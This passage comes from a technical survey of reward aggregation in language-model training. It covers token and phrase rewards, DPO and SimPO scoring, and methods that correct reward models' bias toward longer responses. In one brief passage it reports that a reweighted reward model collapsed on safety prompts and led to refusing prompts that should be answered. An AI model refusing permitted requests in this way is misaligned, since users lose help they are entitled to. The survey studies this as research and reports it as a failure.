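A second problem with $\tau=2$ is that the soft maximum isn't much like a maximum, because no token can have more than $e^{1/2}\approx1.65$ times the influence of another. In a text of four tokens, one with a reward of 0.9 and three with 0.1, the best token has 25% of the influence on the score under a plain average, 33% under the soft maximum at $\tau=2$, and 89% at $\tau=0.25$. At $\tau=2$, both soft forms are close to the average plus or minus a term for length.

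Yang and colleagues found that the soft maximum did worst on summaries, possibly because it favoured long ones. They attribute the result instead to the difficulty of identifying a good summary from a few keywords. But at this temperature the soft maximum and the soft minimum weight the tokens almost equally, and they differ mainly in the sign of the length term. In the prompt task, every prompt had exactly 5 tokens, so the length term cancelled. The soft maximum was then close to a plain average, so any advantage it had there is weak evidence for the idea of a key token.

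Yang and colleagues also varied the temperature of the soft minimum from 0.25 to 4 on news summaries. Over that range, the ratio of lengths at which token rewards stop mattering falls from about 55 to about 1.3. Yet the average ROUGE score, which measures overlap between the generated and reference summaries, stayed between 32.47 and 32.51. This may be because the summaries in each comparison had similar lengths, or because of how the language model used the rewards.

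### Alternating between the reward and the language model

Yang and colleagues learn the reward more than once, because they start from a language model with no special training for the task. Its early texts are poor, and a reward function fitted to them may be wrong about better ones. The method therefore alternates between two stages.

In the first stage, the current language model writes several texts for the same input, 5 in the prompt task and 3 in the summary task. An automatic measure of quality ranks the texts in these experiments, but a person could rank them instead. The program then computes a reward for each token, aggregates the rewards into one score for each text, and adjusts the reward function to make the observed ranking more probable.

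In the second stage, the language model trains on the token rewards for a while. Then the first stage resumes with new texts, updating the existing reward function. These updates happened every 1,000 steps during the first 6,000 of at most 12,000 steps for prompts, and every half pass through the data during the first two of five passes for summaries. In preliminary tests, stopping the updates halfway reduced computation by 25% to 30% without much harm to the results.

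The second stage has two versions. When there are no example texts to learn from, as in the prompt task, the model follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_t\sim\pi}\big[r(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

plus a term that keeps its choices varied. Here $t$ is a position drawn at random from the text. Each token gets credit for its own reward only, and none for the rewards of the tokens that follow it. This makes the training signal less noisy, but a token that sets up a good continuation gets no credit for that.

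It also makes the level of the rewards harmless because, as in basic REINFORCE, adding a constant to every reward does not change the gradient on average. Since the gradient averages over positions, it does not favour longer texts.

When example texts exist, as with summaries, the model learns to reproduce them, but it pays more attention to some tokens than to others. The weight on each token is its reward divided by the total reward of the example:

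$$w_t=\frac{r_t}{\sum_{t'}r_{t'}}$$

In this version, the level of the rewards affects the weights. Two tokens with rewards of 0.6 and 0.2 get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If both rewards were 0.4 higher, the weights would be 0.625 and 0.375. Fitting a reward function to averages can't distinguish these cases, because adding 0.4 to every token's reward raises both texts' scores in a comparison by the same amount. The comparisons therefore don't fully determine the weights. This ambiguity still doesn't affect the length of what the model learns to write, because the example texts determine that.

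In both experiments, a reward that favoured long or short texts could do little to change how much the model wrote, because the prompts had a fixed length and the summaries came from imitating references. Training a policy to maximise total reward when its output length can vary is a harder test of averaging.

### Averaging over phrases

That test comes from a follow-up with some of the same researchers. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a token is too small a unit to reward. Many tokens are fragments of words, such as "Brit" or "neo", whose contribution depends on the tokens that follow. The usual reward network processes text from left to right, so it has to assign a reward to each fragment without using the rest of the word.

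Yin and colleagues give rewards to short phrases instead. To divide the text into phrases, they run the language model over it and measure the *entropy* of the model's prediction at each position, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one token has nearly all the probability. The next token is usually harder to predict at the start of a phrase than inside one, so they start a new phrase wherever the entropy exceeds a cutoff, 1.75 for their smaller models. Cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25 gave phrases of about 10 to 22 tokens on average.

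Yin and colleagues built their two main baselines by changing the cutoff. A cutoff of zero makes every token its own phrase, while a cutoff of 1,000, which no prediction reaches, makes the whole response one phrase with a single reward at the end.

In reward learning, the score of a response is the plain average of its phrase rewards:

$$s=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

where $T$ now counts phrases. Yin and colleagues chose the average after reading examples from their data. In one of them, the question is which trees live longest. The preferred answer names the bristlecone pine and gives its age, while the other talks about soil and climate in general. They conclude that the preferred answers are better on average because they contain key phrases. But this is close to the argument that Yang and colleagues make for the maximum, and a few key phrases in an otherwise ordinary answer would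 fit either function. They do say that other datasets may need a different choice.

### Averages in reward learning, sums in policy training

For the second stage, Yin and colleagues use PPO because existing PPO software can take the phrase rewards without modification. PPO maximises the expected sum of the phrase rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. However, the score fitted to the judges' comparisons is an average of the phrase rewards, so the policy maximises a different quantity.

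Adding a constant $c$ to every phrase reward shows the consequence. In reward learning, both responses' averages rise by $c$:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_t (r^w_t+c)\Big)-\Big(\frac{1}{T_l}\sum_t (r^l_t+c)\Big)=s_w-s_l$$

Under an average, a constant $c$ added to every phrase's reward cancels when two sequences are compared, whatever their lengths, so no number of comparisons can determine it. Under a sum, comparisons between sequences of different lengths provide some information about $c$. Policy training then adds up the learned rewards, so a response with $T$ phrases gains $cT$. Averaging therefore lets a constant that no judge influenced reward or penalize the policy for each phrase it writes.

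If A and B from the earlier example are responses with 4 and 10 phrases, their averages are 0.9 and 0.5, so reward learning gives A a 0.60 probability of being preferred. Their sums are 3.6 and 5.0, so policy training favours B. Subtracting 0.4 from every phrase reward changes the averages to 0.5 and 0.1, which leaves the probability at 0.60, but the sums become 2.0 and 1.0, so policy training favours A. Subtracting 1 from the original rewards instead gives sums of −0.4 and −5.0. Every phrase then has a negative reward, and the policy does best by stopping as soon as it can. All three reward functions fit the judge's preference equally well.

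The penalty for moving away from the original model also adds up over tokens. Each token increases it on average, so longer responses tend to receive a larger penalty. Its coefficient was only 0.01 in these experiments, so the penalty probably did little to limit length.

### What normalising by position removes

Developers normally rescale rewards before giving them to PPO, but Yin and colleagues found that the usual method worked badly for phrase-level rewards. Responses often open with a courtesy that has little content and gets a low reward. Subtracting one overall mean makes these openings look much worse than they are, so the policy learns to leave them out and becomes what Yin and colleagues call an "impolite LM".

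They therefore make the correction depend on position. Let $p=t/T$ be how far through the response a phrase comes, so that $p=1$ for the last one. Using a sample of 60,000 items from the preference data, they record the mean and standard deviation of the phrase rewards at each position, and fit a line to each:

$$\text{Mean}(p)=w\log p+b,\qquad \text{Std}(p)=w'\log p+b'$$

PPO then receives

$$\tilde r_t=\frac{r_t-\text{Mean}(p)}{\text{Std}(p)}$$

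Subtracting the fitted intercept $b$ removes the arbitrary constant. Raising every phrase reward by $c$ would also raise $b$ by $c$, so the subtraction would cancel the change. The three reward functions in the example above would all give the policy the same rewards. Whether the policy is pushed toward longer or shorter outputs therefore no longer depends on how training happened to begin.

The correction does not remove the difference between a sum and an average. A typical phrase at each position now scores about zero, so a response made of typical phrases totals about zero at any length. But if a response's phrases are better than typical, adding more of them raises its total. With an average score of 0.5, 10 phrases total 5 and 20 total 10, although the judge who supplied the labels is supposed to care only about the average. A response with worse-than-typical phrases gets a higher total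 by being shorter. Since the typical phrase comes from a fixed sample, more of the policy's responses should benefit from extra length as training improves it.

How much this matters depends on whether the policy can keep adding good phrases. In one example from Yin and colleagues, a response about earthquakes repeats its last sentence several times, and their reward function gives the repetitions low rewards. A function that did this reliably would discourage padding, but not extra material that is merely relevant.

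The response lengths they report for their main test model, which has 3.8 billion parameters, only partly fit this account. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the original model's responses averaged 1,473 characters. After training, they averaged 2,446 with no normalisation and 2,257 with the position-based correction, which is still about 50% longer than before training. Most of that increase may not come from summing over phrases, because training on a single reward for the whole response also raised the average, to 2,164.

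Subtracting one overall mean cancels the constant $c$ exactly, as the position-based correction does, but it gave 2,420 characters, almost the same as no normalisation. So an arbitrary constant can't have been the main cause of the extra length in this experiment. The benefit of the position-based version must come from something else, probably treating openings and endings differently.

PPO needs a reward for each token, so Yin and colleagues split each phrase's reward evenly among its tokens. When they instead gave every token the full reward, which multiplies a phrase's contribution by its length, the responses shrank to 1,795 characters. They also tried placing the full reward on one token and zeros on the rest. This gives each phrase the same total as the even split, but the responses grew to 2,666 characters. Yin and colleagues suggest that long texts tend to contain some very negative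 phrases, which repeating the reward amplifies and adding zeros dilutes. Since two arrangements with the same total gave quite different lengths, the sum of the rewards doesn't fully explain how much a trained policy writes.

### The same choice without a reward function

Many developers skip the separate reward function and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best-known method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO also combines numbers from individual tokens into a score, so it requires the same choice of aggregation function.

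DPO starts from the usual goal of maximising a reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away, the best possible policy gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Turning this around expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

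The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a score that any language model can compute for itself. As Yin and colleagues put it, DPO uses the log-ratio as the input to a classifier of preferences. And because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, the score is a sum over tokens:

$$s(y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

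Each term acts as an implicit step reward. It is positive when the model is more likely than the reference to write that token, and negative when it is less likely.

This sum is less prone to favor longer sequences than a sum of rewards between 0 and 1. Its terms can have either sign, so extra tokens don't automatically raise it. Training also can't add a constant to the log-probability of every possible next token, because their probabilities must still add up to 1. But length can still decide a comparison. Suppose the model has raised the log-probability of each of A's 4 tokens by 0.9 and of each of B's 10 tokens by 0.5. The sums are again 3.6 and 5.0, so B ranks higher even though the log-probability of each of A's tokens rose by more.

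Length-normalised DPO divides each sum by the number of tokens, which makes the score an average. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues used this version to train the open model Tülu 3 in 2024. The division makes the scores much smaller, so $\beta$ has to be larger. In the example, the averages are 0.9 and 0.5, and with $\beta=2$ the model gives A a probability of 0.69.

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024), goes further and drops the reference model. Its score is the average log-probability of the tokens, and its loss asks for the preferred response to lead by a margin $m$:

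$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-m\Big)$$

Dividing by length is close to essential without a reference model, because a log-probability is never positive and so every extra token lowers the sum. If every token has a probability of one half, the log-probabilities of 4 tokens sum to −2.8 and those of 10 tokens to −6.9. To rank a longer preferred response above a shorter one, training would have to inflate its token probabilities enough to offset the extra tokens. Meng and colleagues report that removing the division led to long and repetitive text.

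Averaging continues to appear in newer methods, including SP3O (2026), which applies it within single sentences, as mentioned earlier.

### What dividing by length costs

The derivation of DPO no longer holds once the score is an average. Suppose that training fits the comparisons perfectly, and let $q(y)$ be the quality that the judges' preferences reflect. Then $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ must equal $q(y)$ plus some constant $k_x$ for the prompt, and solving for the policy gives

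$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{|y|\,(q(y)+k_x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In ordinary DPO, the exponent has no factor of $|y|$. Here, if $q(y)+k_x$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 2, a response of 40 tokens becomes about 7 times as likely as under the reference model, and an equally good response of 120 tokens about 400 times as likely. When $q(y)+k_x$ is negative, the longer response loses more. This is the same pattern as averaging phrase rewards and then adding them up, because a model generates text by multiplying token probabilities, however the training loss scored them. The difference is that $k_x$ isn't arbitrary. It has to take whatever value makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. (Real training stops well short of a perfect fit, so the actual effect is likely to be much smaller than these figures.)

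Neither the sum nor the average distinguishes between important and unimportant tokens, which matters when two responses are nearly identical. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) study models that extract facts from text and write them as structured records. A correct output and an incorrect one may have the same brackets and field names and differ in only one label. They argue that DPO spreads its training signal over all this shared text, and that it can widen the gap between the two outputs while making some of the correct tokens less likely. Dividing by length doesn't fix this, because every token in an output still has equal weight. Fodeh and colleagues instead add a term that raises the probability of correct tokens the model is unsure about.

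Their data also includes pairs of different lengths, for which dividing by length would create a new problem. They make some incorrect outputs by deleting a record from a correct one. Suppose the correct output has 100 tokens, the incorrect one has 80, and the first 60 are identical. In ordinary DPO, the shared tokens cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With length normalisation, each shared token has a weight of $1/100$ in the correct output and $1/80$ in the incorrect one, for a net weight of $-0.0025$. Each later token in the correct output has a weight of $+0.01$. Training would therefore push down 60 correct tokens, each with a quarter of the weight used to push up the rest, only because the correct output is longer.

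## Giving the whole sequence one score and correcting for length

Most developers of language models avoid aggregating rewards. They reason that the reward model should process the whole response and return one score, because the person who compared the two responses read each one to the end and judged it as a whole. The label records only which response was better, so the model doesn't assign rewards to individual tokens or phrases.

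### One score, read at the last token

Developers usually start from a language model that can already follow instructions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, describe the standard construction, which adds a linear layer with random initial weights to turn the network's representation of the whole sequence into one number. The network processes text from left to right, so only its internal state at the last token can depend on the entire response. If $h(x,y)$ is that state, written as a list of numbers, the score is a weighted sum of them:

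$$R(x,y)=w^{\top}h(x,y)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$, and normally the rest of the network too, to minimise the same loss as before, $-\log\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$.

In policy training, the response then counts as a single action with the reward paid at the end. Written out token by token, with the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the reward is

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}R(x,y)&\text{at the end token}\\0&\text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

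As in the earlier REINFORCE example, the score gives every token in a response the same weight, whether it is the key fact or a comma.

Giving the whole sequence one score avoids the risk of choosing a wrong rule for combining token scores. The score can reflect properties that belong to no single token, such as a contradiction between the first paragraph and the last. The arbitrary constant in the reward also stops being a problem, because it counts once per response regardless of length.

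### How length enters anyway

Although nothing is added up, the score can still depend on length, because the network can work out roughly how long a response is and use that to predict the label. Suppose that in pairs of responses that are otherwise alike, judges prefer the longer one 60% of the time. Let $g$ be the amount by which the model scores the longer response higher. The average loss is

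$$-0.6\,\log\sigma(g)-0.4\,\log\sigma(-g)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(g)=0.6$, so $g=\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. A model whose only input is which response is longer would learn exactly this gap. So would a model with access to everything else, because the pairs differ in nothing else.

In real data, responses also differ in quality, and longer ones may be better or worse. Sun and colleagues note that when the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Length is then one more feature with its own weight. If the network could measure quality perfectly, that weight would reflect only the judges' own preference for length. But quality is much harder to compute than length, so the weight also reflects any aspect of quality that correlates with length and that the network can't measure directly.

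*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the longer response wins 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. By the same formula, those rates correspond to gaps of 0.24 to 0.53. In the test data that Chen and colleagues used, always picking the longer response would be right 66% of the time, and their ordinary reward model was right 70.1% of the time. The model was right in 86.8% of pairs when the better response was longer, but did worse than guessing, at 39.3%, when it was shorter.

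Policy training then turns a moderate preference into a near certainty. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the original probability of a response by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a short or a long answer of equal quality, but judges choose the long one 60% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the long answer become $(0.6/0.4)^{1/0.1}=1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the trained policy would write it 98% of the time. The same amplification makes training effective when the gap reflects real quality.

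*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a milder version of this in a summarisation task. Summaries were more than four times as long with no penalty ($\beta=0$) as with $\beta=0.05$, and the longer summaries won only 42% of comparisons with the shorter ones.

### Subtracting a length term after training

The labels don't show why the longer response wins 60% of the time. The judges may have been careless, or the extra text may have been useful. Every correction therefore needs an assumption about how much of the relation between score and length to remove.

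The simplest correction charges a fixed price per character:

$$R'(x,y)=R(x,y)-\alpha\,|y|$$

A common setting is $\alpha=0.001$, so 500 extra characters lower the score by half a point. This assumes that length bias is linear and has the same slope for every reward model, although score scales differ between models. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, applied this setting to two reward models and used each to pick the best and worst of five responses to every prompt. With FsfairX, the penalty reduced the share of pairs in which the chosen response was the longer one from 63% to 41%. With GRM, the share fell from 55% to 26%, which is a strong preference for short responses.

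Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate the bias of each reward model from its own scores. They assume that a score is the sum of a true reward and a term that depends only on length:

$$R(x,y)=R^*(x,y)+b(|y|)$$

They also assume that, for any two lengths, the difference in true reward between responses of those lengths averages zero. Any difference in average score between short and long responses must then come from $b$. To estimate it, they take a large set of scored responses and, at each length, fit a straight line to the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving closer ones more weight. They repeat the fit several times with less weight on outliers. If $\hat R(|y|)$ is the fitted score at a given length, the corrected difference between two responses is

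$$R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)-\big(\hat R(|y_1|)-\hat R(|y_2|)\big)$$

For example, a 400-character response might score 1.0 and a 1,200-character response 1.5. If responses near those lengths average 0.6 and 1.4, the corrected difference is $-0.5+0.8=0.3$, so the shorter response now ranks higher.

Huang and colleagues tested this correction on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. It raised the benchmark score by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. It helped strongly biased models most, changed weakly biased ones little, and needed no new labels or training. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

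If longer responses really are better on average, the method removes that advantage along with the bias. It could also introduce a new bias. Comparisons within a prompt don't determine that prompt's overall score level, but the regression pools responses to all prompts. If the prompts that call for long answers happen to have high score levels, the fitted curve rises with length even when the reward model has no length bias within any prompt. The correction would then create a bias towards short answers.

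### Separating length from quality during training

Chen and colleagues put the separation into the reward model itself. Their network has two linear layers, or heads, at the last token, one for quality ($R^Q$) and one for length ($R^L$). During training, the ordinary comparison loss applies to the sum $R^Q+R^L$. That loss alone would let the two heads share the effect of length in any proportion, so they add a second loss:

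$$\big|\rho(R^Q,|y|)\big|-\rho(R^L,|y|)$$

Here $\rho$ is the linear correlation across a batch of responses. Minimising this loss pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. A third loss pushes the two heads' weights to be orthogonal. For policy training, the developers discard the length head and use $R^Q$ alone.

The 60% example shows how a separate length score keeps the quality head from learning to reward length. Once the length head supplies the score gap of 0.41, the model predicts that the longer response wins with probability 0.6. In the 60% of pairs where it does win, training pushes its score up with strength 0.4, and in the other 40% training pushes its score down with strength 0.6. These pushes cancel because $0.6\times0.4=0.4\times0.6$, so rewarding length in the quality head would not improve the fit.

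With ODIN, the correlation between reward and length was about −0.03, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues also asked eight students to compare responses from policies trained with ODIN to responses of similar average length from policies trained with a length penalty. The students preferred the ODIN policies at all three lengths tested.

Length can still affect which response in a pair scores higher when the correlation is near zero. The quality head's accuracy was 82.4% when the better response was longer and 45.4% when it was shorter. Since the longer response was better in 66% of pairs, these figures imply that the head scored the longer response higher about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The correlation probably doesn't reflect this because Chen and colleagues compute it separately for the preferred and the rejected responses in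 a batch, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts. The network can bring it to zero by lowering the scores of all answers to prompts that tend to get long ones, which has no effect on comparisons within a prompt.

ODIN assumes that true quality has no linear correlation with length. If thorough answers are both longer and better, the quality head's scores have to leave out some of the difference in quality to remain uncorrelated with length.

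Shen and colleagues use a *product of experts*, a technique that combines several models by multiplying their outputs. A main expert with 7 billion parameters learns alongside a bias-only expert with 560 million, and the combined reward is

$$\hat R=\text{Softmax}\big(\log R_{\text{main}}+\log R_{\text{bias}}\big)$$

which is proportional to the product of the two. When experts multiply preference probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model, their score differences add up, so the bias-only expert can absorb the effect of length just as ODIN's length head does. The developers then discard it and train the policy on the main expert's reward.

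Shen and colleagues give the bias-only expert a higher learning rate and add random noise to its input, so that the expert misses most of the meaning and learns only simple patterns. The method doesn't measure length. It assumes that whatever a small model can learn from noisy input is bias, so it would also remove simple cues that deserve credit, such as a clear refusal of a dangerous request.

The bias-only expert may have learned much more than length. Across four model sizes, its accuracy was always within one point of the main expert's (66.7% against 67.5% at the largest size). Length alone could hardly explain such a small gap, because preferred responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones in a widely used release of the same preference data.

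In the clearest result, training with an ordinary reward model made responses 34% longer on average, and training with the main expert made them 14% longer. Human judges gave the policy trained with the main expert a 57% win rate against the other policy, counting ties as half a win. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

### Changing the comparisons

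Developers can also remove the correlation from the data before training. If the longer response wins 60 of 100 comparisons, discarding 20 of those 60 leaves 40 on each side, and the gap becomes $\ln(40/40)=0$. Like the regression, this assumes that length and quality are unrelated. If the longer responses really were better in 60% of the comparisons, balancing would remove that difference from the data.

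Balancing how often the longer response wins and loses also removes less of the length bias than it seems to. If the longer response is 200 tokens longer when it wins and 20 tokens longer when it loses, a score that rises steadily with length still fits the balanced data well. This may partly explain the disappointing results of earlier attempts. According to Chen and colleagues, changes to the training data, including length balancing, either made the reward model less accurate or left a substantial correlation with length.

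Wang and colleagues describe selecting better data as standard industry practice and propose a more automatic way to do it. They rely on RM-Bench, which takes a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt and rewrites both in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the incorrect one does in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. Style therefore doesn't predict correctness across the whole benchmark.

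The method first trains a reward model on all the data, then samples many slightly different versions of its parameters. For each training pair, it computes

$$\chi=-\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\;\ell-L\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on one set of benchmark pairs, $\ell$ is the loss on the training pair and $L$ is the average training loss. A negative $\chi$ means that giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. Wang and colleagues then solve for weights that should improve the Hard results and worsen the Easy ones, and train the model again.

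Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy pairs fell by 14.0, leaving the overall score almost unchanged. The reweighting also caused a collapse on safety prompts that the model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced this collapse to a small class of training pairs. A target that treated each subject area separately gained 10.2 points on Hard pairs and lost 5.6 on Easy ones. Both approaches treat the difference in style between the benchmark's rewrites as bias, but a user may find the detailed version of a correct answer more helpful.

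### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but it also makes outputs longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, examined two datasets in which preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones on average (79.6 against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries). Models trained with ordinary DPO still wrote responses about twice as long on average. A smaller $\beta$ gave longer responses, as the amplification formula predicts.

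Park and colleagues add a cost of $\alpha$ per token to the goal from which DPO is derived. The best policy then becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

Solving for $R$ gives the usual DPO expression plus $\alpha|y|$, and putting that into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

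When the preferred response is longer, the last term weakens the update even though it raises the score difference. It raises the difference without any change in the policy, so the policy has less left to learn from that pair. With $\alpha=0.01$, the strength of the first update falls from 0.50 to 0.27 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

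In the derivation, $R$ is still the reward behind the judges' preferences, and $\alpha$ is a length penalty that the developer adds, so the correction doesn't assume that the judges were wrong. The penalty applies equally to useful sentences and padding, so a high enough $\alpha$ would remove both.

Adding the length term at a fixed $\beta$ made responses much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Park and colleagues also compared models whose responses had similar average lengths. Models with a small $\beta$ and a length term had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than models with a large $\beta$ and no length term. A large $\beta$ keeps responses short by restricting every change to the policy, while the length term still lets the policy change in other ways.

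Part of the growth in output length may come from DPO's sum over tokens rather than from the preference labels. Lu, Li and colleagues, in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the algorithm itself depends on length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes a similar argument and reports that a modified likelihood made outputs 10% to 40% shorter while improving performance.

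### Editing the units that track length

Shinoda and colleagues leave the data and the training alone and change the reward model's internal computation when it scores a response. Their method, CIRM, uses 500 examples to measure how closely the activation of each neuron at the last token follows the length of the response. It does the same for four other features: the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages, and the overlap with the prompt's wording. CIRM then selects the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations and fixes their activations at the median value, $m^*$. The difference between two responses becomes

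$$R(x,y_1;\,m^*)-R(x,y_2;\,m^*)$$

so the selected neurons no longer respond to differences between them. The selection covered 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX, and the neurons most strongly related to these features were mostly in the early layers.

The method assumes that these neurons encode little besides bias. A neuron that tracks length might also help detect whether an answer is complete, and editing it would remove that information too. Shinoda and colleagues used a search to choose how many neurons to edit. The search led to small numbers, which limits both the loss of useful information and the amount of bias the method can correct.

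The following table gives RM-Bench accuracy in percent. The GRM and FsfairX results come from Shinoda and colleagues, and the Gemma 2 9B results come from Wang and colleagues.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| GRM | Regression on length | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
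| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX | Regression on length | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighted data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

A model that responded only to correctness would do about equally well in all three columns. Regression on length nearly achieves this for GRM, but for FsfairX it reverses the bias, so the model does best when the correct response is plainer. CIRM avoids large losses on Easy pairs mainly because it changes little. With FsfairX, it left the share of pairs in which the chosen response was longer at 63%.

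CIRM did better when Shinoda and colleagues used the corrected reward models to label data for DPO. With labels from GRM, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 47.5% to 50.1%, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. The average response didn't get shorter, so the gain probably didn't come from brevity. The simple length penalty produced a higher length-adjusted win rate, 44.5%, but the unadjusted rate fell to 40.2%.

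### When the right length depends on the prompt

A penalty per token or a single curve treats a given length the same for every prompt. But 300 words is too long for a user who asked for one sentence and too short for one who asked for an essay. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, reject the assumption that people always prefer longer responses and propose an adaptive correction. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* notes that fine-tuned language models often fail to follow explicit length instructions. Its method trains the reward model on additional data to distinguish people's content preferences from the length the prompt requires.

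## Reading preferences as judgements of decisions

Sums, averages and whole-sequence scores all treat a comparison as a judgement about results, where the preferred sequence contains more of what the judge wants. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead compare how good the decisions in each sequence were. A sequence then loses points for each decision that was worse than the best one available, so an extra step doesn't lower the score if it was the best step to take.

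Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids crashing but scrapes the wall. Only the scrape is penalised, so the sum of step rewards is higher for the clip in which the car is about to crash. They suspect that most people would prefer the clip with the scrape.

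### Regret and optimal advantage

Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards if every decision is the best one available. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ first and makes the best decisions after that. The *optimal advantage* of an action is the difference:

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The *regret* of a clip with $n$ steps is the total that its decisions lost:

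$$\text{regret}=-\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The sequence score is the regret with its sign reversed, so the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1)$$

If nothing in the environment is random, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t+V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

This is the value of the starting position, minus the reward collected and the value of the final position.

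Suppose an agent has to reach a goal and receives a reward of −1 for every step. Two clips of two steps begin on the same square, five steps from the goal, so $V^*(s_0)=-5$. Both have a partial return of −2. In one clip, the agent walks towards the goal and ends three steps away, so its regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. In the other, it walks away from the goal and ends seven steps away, so its regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. Each wrong step adds 2 to the regret, because the agent loses 1 on that step and 1 on another step to undo it. The sum model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives the clip that approaches the goal a 98% chance.

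In a random environment, the definition based on $A^*$ also excludes the effect of luck. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket gets a large reward from what was probably a bad decision. The sum model gives this outcome a higher score than not buying a ticket, while the regret model doesn't.

### What happens to length

A clip of optimal decisions has zero regret whether it lasts 10 steps or 100. The optimal advantage of an action is never positive, so adding a step can't raise a clip's score.

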